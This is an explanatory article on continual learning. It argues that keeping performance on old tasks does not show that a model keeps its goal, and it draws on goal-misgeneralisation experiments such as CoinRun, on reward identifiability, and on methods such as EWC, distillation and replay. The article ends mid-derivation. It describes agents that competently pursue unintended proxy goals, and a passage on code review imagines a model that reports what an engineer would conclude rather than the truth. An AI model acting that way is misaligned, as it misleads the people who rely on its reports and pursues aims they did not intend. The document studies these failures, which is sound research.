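# Preserving old-task performance versus preserving an objective in continual learning

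## What is preserved when a model keeps learning

Continual learning is the practice of training a model on a sequence of tasks or experiences rather than on all the data at once. Usually, developers collect a large dataset, shuffle it, train the model on the mixture, and then leave its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs) fixed. This works until there are new facts or tasks for the model to learn. Retraining from scratch is expensive, and *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, points out that keeping the old data for reuse also raises privacy problems. It is cheaper to keep training the existing model on the new material alone.

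Training a model on new tasks can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of performance on earlier tasks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a classic example in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 3 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. They then taught it the 17 sums that include a two. Within five trials of the new sums, the network's accuracy on the old ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of them right. People who learn two competing lists of word pairs also forget some of the first list, but more gradually.

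The network forgot that 3 + 1 = 4, although nobody had trained it to forget. Such networks store what they learn in a single set of weights shared by every sum, so each adjustment for a new sum also disturbs the old ones. Designers cannot simply remove this sharing, because it also lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen.

Protecting old knowledge can make it harder for a model to learn anything new. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe a continuum with a failure at each end. A system with too much plasticity keeps losing what it knew. One with too much stability shows entrenchment, where the patterns it learnt early become so fixed in the weights that it can hardly learn later ones. A developer can get perfect stability by halting all updates, but the model then learns nothing more. Replaying all past experience or giving every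 task its own model also works to some extent, but Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that this shifts the difficulty to storage and computation, which keep growing.

Practical methods fall somewhere in between, and most belong to one of three families. Penalty methods penalize changes to the weights or outputs that mattered to earlier tasks. Replay methods mix stored or generated examples of the old tasks into the new training data. Freezing methods lock part of the network and train only the remaining or newly added parts.

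All three aim at retention, meaning performance on an old task, measured after training on new ones. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic approach as retaining input-output pairs and gives an example of what this can miss. In the strategy game StarCraft II, an early rush of cheap units can win the match outright, so good players wall off their bases. Because the walls work, the rush seldom happens, and a memory of concrete episodes may hold almost nothing about the threat that explains why players build this way. Similarly, stored examples preserve a goal only to the extent that they determine what the goal is.

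### Three things called "the objective"

Papers on continual learning speak constantly of objectives, and the word covers at least three different things.

One is the training loss, a number that measures error and that the training algorithm pushes down. Chen and colleagues write the aim of continual learning as choosing weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss summed over every task in the sequence:

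$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $D_t$ is the data for task $t$, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the two. A model learning task ten usually has little or none of the data for tasks one to nine, so it cannot compute the sum directly. Preserving the objective in this sense means keeping the old terms of the sum small.

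In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, "the objective" more often refers to the reward that defines a task. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, treat a task as a package of states, actions, rules for how actions change states, and a reward function $R$. The agent's job is to find the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return. For an agent that runs indefinitely, that return is

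$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two tasks can share a maze down to the last wall and differ only in $R$.

The behavioural objective is the goal that best describes what the learner does across situations, including ones it was not trained on. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. The paper defines the behavioural objective as what would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Its example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red.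 "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. Only the agent's behaviour in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would show which description fits it.

People specify the loss and the reward, and both are external to the learner, so later training cannot alter them. The reward function for task one is the same after task ten, and only the agent's score on it can change. The behavioural objective, by contrast, is a property of the trained system, and any update to the weights might change it. Objective drift is such a change during further learning, whether or not retention changes.

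Continual-learning researchers usually measure what a model preserves by its loss or reward, because they can compute both and a benchmark needs a number. Mitchell and colleagues note that "task" in this field typically means a context in which one can assign a loss to an input-output pair. Pan and colleagues define stability as the ability to maintain performance on previously learned tasks. These definitions leave out very little for a network that sorts photographs, since nobody cares what objective the network has as long as it sorts them correctly.

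This usage becomes riskier when developers want to preserve a system's values. Chen and colleagues formulate continual alignment, the repeated updating of a language model to fit changing human preferences, as satisfying current preferences while preserving "historically validated alignment behavior". That target still concerns behaviour on cases somebody has already checked. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), another survey, warns that updates can add useful capabilities while gradually overwriting aligned behaviour, and finds that most remedies optimise retention in general instead of singling out the knowledge that alignment depends on.

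### What talk of a goal commits one to

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if an observer can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well. The definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally, desire it, or be conscious. It draws on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims.

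This definition is so permissive that, as Hubinger and colleagues concede, even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, namely to behave like a bottle cap. That description is true but useless. A goal description is useful when it predicts choices in situations that weren't used to form it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) turn this concern into a formal test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare the probability of an agent's observed path under a mixture of reward-seeking agents with its probability under a mixture of "devices", which are fixed policies that pursue nothing. The test justifies attributing a goal only if the reward-seeking agents explain the path better on average.

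There is some evidence that trained agents' choices can be predicted. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to fetch objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects. The training did not determine how the agents should choose between novel pairs, but a single score per object predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. These are small agents in a toy world, but their preferences were orderly enough to make "goal" a somewhat useful description.

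None of this shows what computation produces the choices. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, mesa-objective, for a goal that a network explicitly represents and uses to search among possible actions. A network might have a stable behavioural objective without having a mesa-objective.

### From "still does the old tasks" to "still has the old goal"

People conflate preserving old-task performance with preserving an objective when they infer, usually implicitly, that if a learner still does its old tasks as well as before, it is still pursuing the same goal.

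If a model gave exactly the same outputs on every possible input after further training, its behavioural objective could not have changed, since that objective is only a description of those outputs across situations. Tests of old tasks cover only a sample of inputs. That sample may be good enough for a digit classifier whose test images resemble the ones it receives in use. For an agent acting in an open-ended environment, the untested situations vastly outnumber the tested ones, so preserved performance on old tasks is weaker evidence that the objective is unchanged.

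New training may change a model's goal even when it concerns something else, because it changes weights that the old behavior also depends on. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost the ones addition facts when it was trained on the twos, though nothing in the new training was meant to remove them. A method that protects performance on old data resists weight changes that affect behavior on that data, but it may put up much less resistance to changes that affect behavior only in other situations.

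The inference also depends on the earlier goal having been the intended objective, meaning the goal the designers wanted the learner to pursue. Langosco and colleagues stress that a model trained to optimise a reward may instead pursue a proxy, a goal that agrees with the intended objective on the training data but can disagree elsewhere. A continual-learning method could preserve such a proxy perfectly. A high retention score doesn't show whether the model's goal has changed, or whether that goal was the intended one in the first place.

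### Skill and goal can change separately

Suppose an agent plans using two learned models, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that evaluates how good each outcome is. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses such a planner to distinguish failures caused by a lack of skill from failures caused by the wrong goal. Further training could damage either model, both or neither, so the agent might lose its goal but keep its skill, or the reverse.

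If both parts survive, the agent keeps its skill and its goal. Brown and Young's agents are a partial example. After a second stage of training on a different object, they still valued features of the first object, even where the second stage didn't reward those features.

Suppose an agent has learnt to cross a video-game level full of pits to reach a coin, and later training spoils only its sense of how far it can jump. It falls into the pits, but it still walks straight to a coin on open ground because it has kept the goal despite losing the skill. If the later training had spoiled the goal too, the agent would also wander past the coin on open ground. Its score on the original level would be equally bad in both cases, so telling them apart requires an easier situation where lack of skill is no obstacle.

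The remaining combination, in which a model keeps its skill but its goal changes, matters most here. Shah and colleagues give a small example of an agent that never stops learning. It earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. At first the agent chops so clumsily that any improvement increases its reward, and its behaviour fits "chop sustainably" as well as "chop as fast as possible". Once competent, it cuts down all the trees in most of its environments and then earns almost nothing for a long time. Much later, it learns to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remain and to chop readily when there are seven or more. The agent kept its chopping skill throughout, but the goal that best describes its behaviour changed, in this case for the better.

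One could object that the agent sought reward all along and only learned how forests work. The objection has some merit, and one gridworld probably cannot settle it, because the agent's behavior there fits both explanations.

Intact skill also makes a wrong goal more harmful. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had learnt to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little harm. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and scored far worse than if it had stood still. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly argues that if the planner's ranking of outcomes is biased, a better model of the world only helps it pursue the wrong outcomes more competently.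 Continual-learning methods exist to keep skills intact, so they could make any drift in the goal more consequential.

Scores on old tasks can also mislead by falling when the ability is still there. French reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very quickly, although later work found cases where the loss was more severe. Meinert and colleagues describe work by Kessler and others on tasks in which the same observation calls for incompatible actions under different objectives. An agent can do badly on an old task in this setting because it cannot identify which objective currently applies. Kessler's group kept a separate output layer for each policy and used reward feedback to pick the layer, so they could distinguish an agent that had lost the old policy from one that was using the wrong policy.

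The change was visible in Kessler's tasks because the two objectives required different actions in the tested situations. Such a situation is a conflict test. If the old tasks contain no conflict tests, an agent that has kept its objective and an equally skilled agent that has switched to another can get identical retention scores.

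## Why past behaviour does not settle which goal produced it

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated agents that keep their skill in a new setting but use it to pursue an unintended goal. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. A program generates new levels, so the agent cannot simply memorise one route. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

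The reward was correct throughout, but in every training level an agent seeking the coin and an agent heading right would have earned the same 10 points by the same path. The agent learnt nothing further between training and testing, so drift does not explain its behaviour in testing. The example matters for continual learning because a method that perfectly preserved the agent's play on the original levels would preserve behaviour that fits both goals.

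Even the conclusion that the agent heads for the end of the level was premature. The training algorithm produces an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. If the actor had the same target, it should have stopped at the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the experiment to explain how misalignment arises, describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That description fits the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels, but "move right" is a better fit for its behaviour at the permeable wall.

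When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. Those levels gave the agent conflict tests while it was still learning.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why rare conflict tests do not always work. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing and the best possible score on each level is at most 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most $\alpha$ from its average score. Real training stops short of the best average, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with an agent that follows the proxy completely. The theorem shows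 only that this can happen, and in CoinRun 2% was enough to change the outcome. The same reasoning applies to a retention score averaged over old levels. If one old level in a hundred is distinguishing, a complete switch to the proxy lowers the score by at most one point in a hundred.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

In one of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would follow an object's colour or its shape, rather than an object or a position as in CoinRun. They trained the agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way). Whether that is a mistake depends on what the designers intended. If they wanted lines, the agent had the wrong goal, but nothing in its training had distinguished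 lines from yellow things.

An agent that seems to prefer colour to shape may just be relying on one colour channel to find its target. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) tested over 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze. The agents receive each image as three channels, which are separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one. When a green line replaced the red line in the test, many agents chose it over the yellow gem, as if they now preferred shape to colour. With a plain black background, agents choosing between a red line and a green line split roughly evenly. Their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

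Much of the apparent preference for colour or shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of channel, but not all of it. An agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for a little over half the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line, and a few agents behaved unlike any of the others. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who retrained the agent ten times would probably never have seen this behaviour.

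### When a failure counts as a failure of goal

An agent that misses the coin might have the wrong goal or might just be lost. Langosco and colleagues separate these cases with their comparison of agents and devices. For a path $\tau$, the two mixtures are

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

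Here $R$ runs over possible reward functions and $d$ over fixed policies, called devices. Each $\eta$ is a prior, the weight given to a reward function or device before anyone sees the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its paths there.

They tested the definition in a small gridworld. One policy walked reliably to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability above 0.999 that it was an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. They concede that the method doesn't scale, because a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down and the sums soon become intractable.

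The formula also shows why more of the same evidence does not help. By Bayes' rule, the relative odds of two goals after seeing a path are

$$\frac{\eta_{\rm agt}(R_1\mid\tau)}{\eta_{\rm agt}(R_2\mid\tau)}=\frac{p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R_1)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R_2)}\cdot\frac{\eta_{\rm agt}(R_1)}{\eta_{\rm agt}(R_2)}$$

If both goals make the observed path equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This is true on CoinRun's training levels, so an observer who watched a million of them would still have only the prior odds.

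Shah and colleagues also require the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning from scratch. Suppose someone puts the coin on a ledge that the CoinRun agent has never learnt to reach, and the agent runs on to the end. By Langosco and colleagues' definition this is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent acts purposefully and scores nothing, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. Their definition is more useful for a model that keeps learning, because later training can damage a skill and leave the model doing something else quite competently.

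Past behaviour can also be consistent with more than one goal outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model had to ask for the values of exactly two unknowns. The examples were consistent both with asking only when necessary and with always asking something first. Given 6 + 2, where there was nothing to ask, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering.

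### Many reward functions, one behaviour

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove that many reward functions can fit the same data, even when the data are unlimited. For each kind of data they study, they identify exactly which changes to a reward function leave the data unchanged.

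A corridor of four squares, A to D, is enough to see how. The agent starts at B, and the coin lies at D and ends the episode. Rewards one step later count for 0.9 as much. Three reward functions could lie behind the agent's behaviour:

| Move | Coin reward | Shaped reward | Right-end reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C to D (coin) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C back to B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
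| Between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the coin reward, walking straight from B to D is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under the shaped reward it is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is again 0.9. Stepping back to B once on the way lowers the total to 0.729 under both. The shaped reward pays a bonus for entering C and takes it back when the agent leaves. The general rule, called potential shaping, is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

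where $s$ is the state before action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero where the episode ends. In the corridor, $\Phi$ is 0.5 at C and 0 elsewhere. The bonuses cancel along any complete route, so shaping never changes which policies are best, in this corridor or in any other environment.

The right-end reward gives 1 for reaching D, whether or not the coin is there. In the original corridor, it matches the coin reward on every move. If the coin is moved to A, the coin reward and the shaped reward both lead the agent left, while the right-end reward leads it right, away from the coin. States with the coin at A never occurred in the original corridor, so no amount of data from it could have constrained the reward in those states.

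Not knowing whether an agent has the coin reward or the shaped one is harmless, since the two lead to the same choices everywhere. Not knowing whether it has the coin reward or the right-end one is harmful as soon as somebody moves the coin. Skalse and colleagues put the distinction generally. Let $f(R)$ be what one observes of an agent with reward $R$, and $g(R)$ what one needs to get right. The observations are sufficient if

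$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. For a model that keeps learning, $f$ is its behaviour on the old tasks. If $g$ is also its behaviour on the old tasks, the condition holds trivially, and a developer who cares about nothing else can stop there. If $g$ includes what the model will do in situations it hasn't met, the condition can fail, and a perfect record on the old tasks does not repair it.

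Two rewards that explain past behaviour equally well can give an action different values even in a situation that does not look very new. Suppose an action leads to one of two river banks with equal probability. A reward of 1 for the left bank and 0 for the right gives the action an average value of 0.5, and so does the reverse. If the current shifts and the action now leads to the right bank nine times in ten, its value is 0.1 under the first reward and 0.9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the odds of an action's outcomes change, the inferred reward could assign that action any value. The result depends on letting rewards vary with where an action leads, and it does not hold for simpler kinds of reward.

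How much this matters depends on why one wants to know the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imitating a demonstrator does not require knowing the demonstrator's true intentions, but understanding the demonstrator's preferences does. A continual-learning method that reproduces a model's old outputs is closer to imitation, though its users often want the assurance that would come from understanding the model's objective.

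### Equally accurate models that behave differently in use

This problem also arises in supervised learning, where it is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Its simplest example is an epidemic model. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with two, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. In the paper's simulation, two pairs that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

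The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Average accuracy on the usual test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

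Another of their experiments is closer to continual learning. The researchers fine-tuned one large pretrained network 30 times on the same images, varying only the random seed and how they set the starting values for fine-tuning. The resulting models again had almost the same accuracy on the usual test, at 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but on low-contrast images the standard deviation was 1.9 points. Further training of the same network had therefore produced models that performed similarly on the usual test but varied more on low-contrast images.

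D'Amour and colleagues show how much models that perform equally well can differ. Their results do not show objectives changing, because the study measured accuracy and an image classifier has no meaningful goal. A method that maintains old-task performance keeps the model within the set of models that do equally well on the old tasks, but further training can move it from one member of that set to another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that in reinforcement learning this set can include agents that pursue different objects with equal skill.

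The agents in CoinRun misgeneralised in the same way across several seeds, so the choice of goal was not random even though the data left it open. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some solutions more easily than others, usually settles such choices. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that they achieve more often on the way to it. In another of their mazes, agents earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even keys they didn't need. Picking up keys happens more often than opening chests, and in training it had nearly always led to reward. A developer who knew these biases well could predict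 which goal an agent would learn, but the prediction would depend on knowledge of the learner as well as its past behaviour.

### If a goal is only behaviour

A sceptic can fairly ask what could change about a goal if the behaviour stays the same. On this view, the CoinRun agent has no hidden goal of reaching the coin or running right behind its moves. Perfectly preserving its behaviour would then preserve its goal by definition, and the worry about drifting objectives would be confused.

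The reply does not depend on a hidden goal. An agent that fetches coins and an agent that runs right behave differently in levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end, but nobody has observed them in those levels yet.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have a definition that makes this precise. They treat an agent as a map

$$\Gamma: \mathcal{I} \to \Pi$$

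from every possible change to its environment, $\mathcal{I}$, to the policy it would follow after that change. If further training leaves the whole of $\Gamma$ as it was, the sceptic's conclusion follows. Training and testing, however, only ever touch a subset $\mathcal{S}$ of those changes, usually a small one. Friedl and colleagues call an environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies throughout $\mathcal{S}$. They then prove that if the goals lead to very different results somewhere outside $\mathcal{S}$, and the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well inside it, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one outside.

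A model can answer flawlessly for a long time without having learned to be honest. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and every label they give it is right. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what a human engineer would conclude. Its answers would be the same either way until it met a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

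Testing every case might close the gap, but it is not feasible for a language model or a robot. The number of tests grows quickly even in Brown and Young's toy mazes, which contain nothing but the objects. They could test all 276 pairs of their 24 objects, but offering three objects at a time would have required 2,024 combinations.

A more promising approach is to predict untested behaviour from tested behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent and derive bounds on its behaviour in unobserved environments. These bounds set a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone, so behaviour is evidence about goals, but the evidence is limited. Friedl and colleagues add that the bounds cover only proxies that stay statistically correlated with the true objective when the environment changes.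 In CoinRun, that correlation disappears once the coin's position is random.

A further difficulty arises only for systems that keep learning. Two networks with different weights can produce the same outputs for every input, but because training changes the weights, the same update could make them behave differently. Even if someone could preserve a system's current behaviour completely, that would not guarantee that its goal survives the next round of training.

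### Alignment as a problem of generalisation

If the missing evidence is all about untested situations, perhaps there is no need to talk about goals. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) take this approach in *Alignment via Generalization*, where they propose to reduce alignment to the question of whether a model that meets the requirements it was trained on also meets requirements it has never encountered.

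Each requirement has its own measure of loss $\ell$, its own distribution of situations $D$, and a threshold $c$ for acceptable loss. (They call these requirements "proxies", which is a different use of the word.) A self-driving car might have one requirement for imitating human drivers on ordinary roads and another for avoiding collisions in rare hazards. For a model $h$, and a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ from which requirements come, the quantity to minimise is the chance of violating one:

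$$\Pr_{(\ell,D,c)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)] > c\Big]$$

One advantage of this over an average score is that a car cannot make up for hitting pedestrians by driving even better on wide roads once it drives well enough on them. The requirement about hazards can also be given a lot of weight, however rare hazards are.

The approach also provides guarantees. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a developer wants to catch any model that violates more than 5% of requirements by a margin of more than 0.1. Under Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound, the developer can do this by drawing 120 fresh requirements and testing the model on 35 examples of each. Such a model would pass all 120 at most 5% of the time. The bound makes no assumptions about the model's size, inner workings or goal.

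This is probably the best available answer to anyone who finds talk of goals too vague to test. It is also consistent with the reply to the sceptic, since in both the problem is behaviour that nobody has observed. But the guarantee covers only the distribution $\mathcal{T}$. If every requirement that developers write for CoinRun has the coin at the right-hand end, the agent that runs right will pass all 120. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say it is still an open question how to choose requirements that capture what people intend, and how many of them a model must train on before it will meet the rest. Thinking about rival goals is still one of the better ways to find the missing requirements, because it suggests where to move the coin.

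The guarantee also requires the model to be fixed before the test begins. Each update produces a different $h$, and the old certificate does not carry over to it. If developers use the test results to decide which update to keep, they need fresh requirements to check the one they chose. The usual practice in continual learning is to rerun the same old-task tests after each update, which checks for forgetting on those tasks but does not check the model's behaviour on any other requirements.

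## What penalties, replay and distillation hold fixed

Each continual-learning method holds some quantity steady on some set of inputs. Which changes it resists depends on that quantity and those inputs.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) works on the weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reason that a large network can do the same job with many different settings of its weights, so a good solution for a new task B probably lies near the network's solution for an old task A. They look for it by adding a penalty to B's loss:

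$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Here $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and $F_i$ is the stiffness of the spring. It is the weight's Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in that weight:

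$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*_A}$$

The inputs $x$ all come from task A. After computing $F_i$, a developer can throw away the old data and keep two extra numbers per weight.

The justification is Bayesian. Adel (2025) explains in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* that the probability distribution over the weights after one task becomes the starting distribution for the next. This distribution is too complicated to compute exactly for a neural network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centered on the old weights and treat each weight as independent of the others.

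Dropping the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix matters for goals. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the penalty with the full matrix $F$, as $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-\theta^*_A)^\top F(\theta-\theta^*_A)$. The off-diagonal entries describe how weights act together. If raising one weight and lowering another leaves the old outputs unchanged, the full penalty for making both changes is zero, while the diagonal version penalizes each change separately.

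A full matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries, so most developers use only the diagonal, which is a rough substitute. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports that the diagonal scores about 0.09 in its test network on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.01 for a matrix that treats all weights alike. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that the usual way of computing the Fisher information in this field is even cruder than the shortcut that optimisation researchers already debate.

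EWC works, within limits. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Penalising changes to all weights equally left the network too little freedom to learn the new task, but with EWC it learnt new tasks and kept the old ones. On sets of ten Atari games, an agent without EWC never learnt to play more than one, while an agent with EWC learnt several but scored less than ten separate networks would have. The researchers also added noise to the weights of an agent that played Breakout. Noise in directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information should have been harmless, but it lowered the score as much as noise that merely avoided the important weights. They concluded that EWC treats some weights as unimportant when they do matter.

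EWC is ultimately a way of protecting outputs. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive the connection for models that generate text. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

For small changes to the weights, the full-matrix penalty with $\lambda = 1$ is approximately the KL divergence between the old and new outputs, averaged over the old task's inputs. This divergence is zero when the outputs are identical, so the penalty is approximately zero for any small change that preserves the outputs on those inputs, even if it alters the outputs on other inputs.

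### Learning without forgetting

Learning without forgetting protects the outputs directly and needs no old data at all. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, consider an image classifier that has to learn new categories after its developers have lost access to the original training images. Before training, they run every new image through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the old categories. They then add an output layer for the new task and train the whole network on

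$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{new}-\lambda_o\sum_i y_o'^{(i)}\log\hat{y}_o'^{(i)}$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $y_o'$ are the recorded probabilities and $\hat{y}_o'$ the current ones, both softened so that small probabilities count for more. With the softening that Li and Hoiem chose, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Training one network to match another's outputs in this way is known as distillation.

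Li and Hoiem's method holds fixed the old network's outputs on the *new* images. If the old task was naming objects and the new one is recognising scenes, a photograph of a kitchen must keep getting roughly the same object labels as before. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may be a poor sample of the old task's domain, but old-task accuracy held up well in their experiments. A nearly identical method, A-LTM, led its developers to the opposite conclusion, that the old data must be kept. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of datasets. They started from a network trained on a large dataset and added small tasks, while the A-LTM experiments did the reverse.

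Distillation on new-task inputs has an advantage over EWC for preserving an objective, because it records how the old model responds to situations it was never trained on, and some of those could be conflict tests. EWC computes its penalty on situations from the old task, where two candidate goals may agree perfectly. The advantage of distillation depends entirely on which situations the new task contains.

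### Replay and gradient episodic memory

Replay is the simplest method. The developer keeps a memory $\mathcal{M}_k$ of examples from each old task $k$ and adds their loss to the loss on the new data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{new}(\theta)+\sum_{k}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{M}_k}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on one stored example. The constraint covers only the stored inputs and their correct answers.

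Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show with a very simple model why old examples have to enter the training data. Suppose a model produces an old kind of output with probability $\beta$ and a new kind with probability $1-\beta$, and the two kinds never overlap. If $p_n$ is the distribution of new data, $q_n$ the model's version of it and $q_\beta$ the model as a whole, the loss from training on new data alone is

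$$\mathrm{KL}(p_n\|q_\beta)=\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(p_n\|q_n)$$

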